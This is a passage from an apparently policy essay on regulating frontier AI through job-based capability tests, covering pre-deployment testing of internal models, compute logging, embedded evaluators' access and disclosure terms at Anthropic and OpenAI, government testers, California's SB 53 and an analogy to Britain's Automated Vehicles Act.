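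The trigger has no effect on a model that nobody tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few staff used a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access.

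The remedy is to require the test before wide internal use and again after any large improvement. Outside access at this stage is feasible. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. At GDPval's $86 per review, grading 200 tasks three times each would cost about $52,000 a round, which is little for such companies. They would probably object more to making their researchers wait a month to use a new model.

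The regulator also needs a way to find out that a model exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, including which model it used, and publish a summary every two weeks for a third-party auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to check whether companies had slowed down AI research, but the same log would reveal heavy use of a model that isn't on the list of tested models. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, for instance by using computers outside the log. With further checks, they think the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the scheme.

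Finally, the assignments go out of date as jobs change. Replacing 40 of the 200 each year would take about 540 hours of professionals' time, or $54,000, plus the cost of writing the new ones. Keeping the other 160 would let the regulator compare scores from year to year. But it may become harder to find professionals who still work without AI. Comparing models with people who use it would raise the standard, so a model could improve a great deal while its score stayed the same. The regulator should record a large stock of unaided work soon, even if it doesn't need all of it yet.

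### Evaluators inside the companies

Several of these countermeasures depend on outsiders working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, and EconoTimes reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

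OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

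| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI rules on further requests |
| What the company can keep out of print | Material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what fits them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
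| What the evaluator can still disclose | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and missing confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how limits affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

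OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they won't measure whether a model can do a job. An embedded evaluator could publish the results of a job-based test more easily than the results of those assessments. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, most of the informative evidence was confidential company information. In a job-based test, the assignments and grades belong to the tester, so the evaluator could publish the score, the margin and the test conditions without revealing how the developer built the model.

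Under Transluce's terms, though, even the bare score would stay private for models used only internally, which are the models a warning line is supposed to catch. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is not a public authority. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, which an attacker could exploit, but a threshold result should go to the regulator immediately because every month of delay reduces lead time.

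Some common rules for independent evaluations are emerging. Transluce will report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard on minimum conditions for these evaluations. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the standard also requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. How to fund evaluators is still unresolved. Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. This protects its independence but would be hard to sustain if the law required a test of every important model. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

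### Public testers and California's law

A government could run the tests itself. OpenAI proposed in June that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

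Grading alone would take the work of about 18 full-time staff if five leading companies each submitted six models a year. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, so grading 200 tasks three times each would take about 1,090 hours per model, or about 33,000 hours a year for all 30 models. Eighteen people could not cover 40 occupations, so a public body would need several hundred part-time experts on call. A government could afford this, but organising it would take time. Khan thinks that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

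To deal with redactions, Khan also proposes that developers file an unredacted report with the regulator in confidence, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about what the public may see. For a job-based trigger, the regulator could then check whether a developer had left a model or a test run out of its report.

Such checks could build on an existing California law, SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. They conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. A developer could write a job-based trigger into the safety framework it publishes under the law, and the state could then check whether the developer had run the test it promised. Dean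 and Larsen recommend the same route as a starting point for compute disclosures because they want misreporting to carry a penalty. But the developer would still choose the occupations and the cut-off, and could set a threshold that its models won't reach for years.

### A human standard in a statute

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human standard for self-driving vehicles but leaves the test for meeting it to be decided later. The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted.

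That work has taken years. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government published its draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). There are ten, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They describe how a careful and competent driver behaves, under five themes that include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. BIBA (2026) reports that the consultation closed in September and that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The technical assessments that the principles will guide will then still have to turn phrases such as "anticipating hazards" into pass marks.

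An AI law could divide the work in the same way. The statute would name the standard, such as the work of a competent professional in occupations relevant to severe risks, and later rules would set the occupations, the assignments, the margin of error and the burden of proof. The regulator could update the test without new legislation. Khan notes that in the United States, changes to binding rules still require public consultation and stated reasons. These requirements slow changes down, but also make it harder for the companies being tested to shape the standard in private.

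The division is riskier for AI than for cars. A company needs authorisation before its vehicle can drive itself on British roads, so the public is protected while officials work out the measurement, and the company has a strong reason to help them finish. But under a capability threshold, the developer has no obligation until somebody can show that its model has reached the standard, so it gains from delay. The statute would therefore need an interim rule, such as treating every model above a certain amount of training compute as having reached the threshold until the test is ready.
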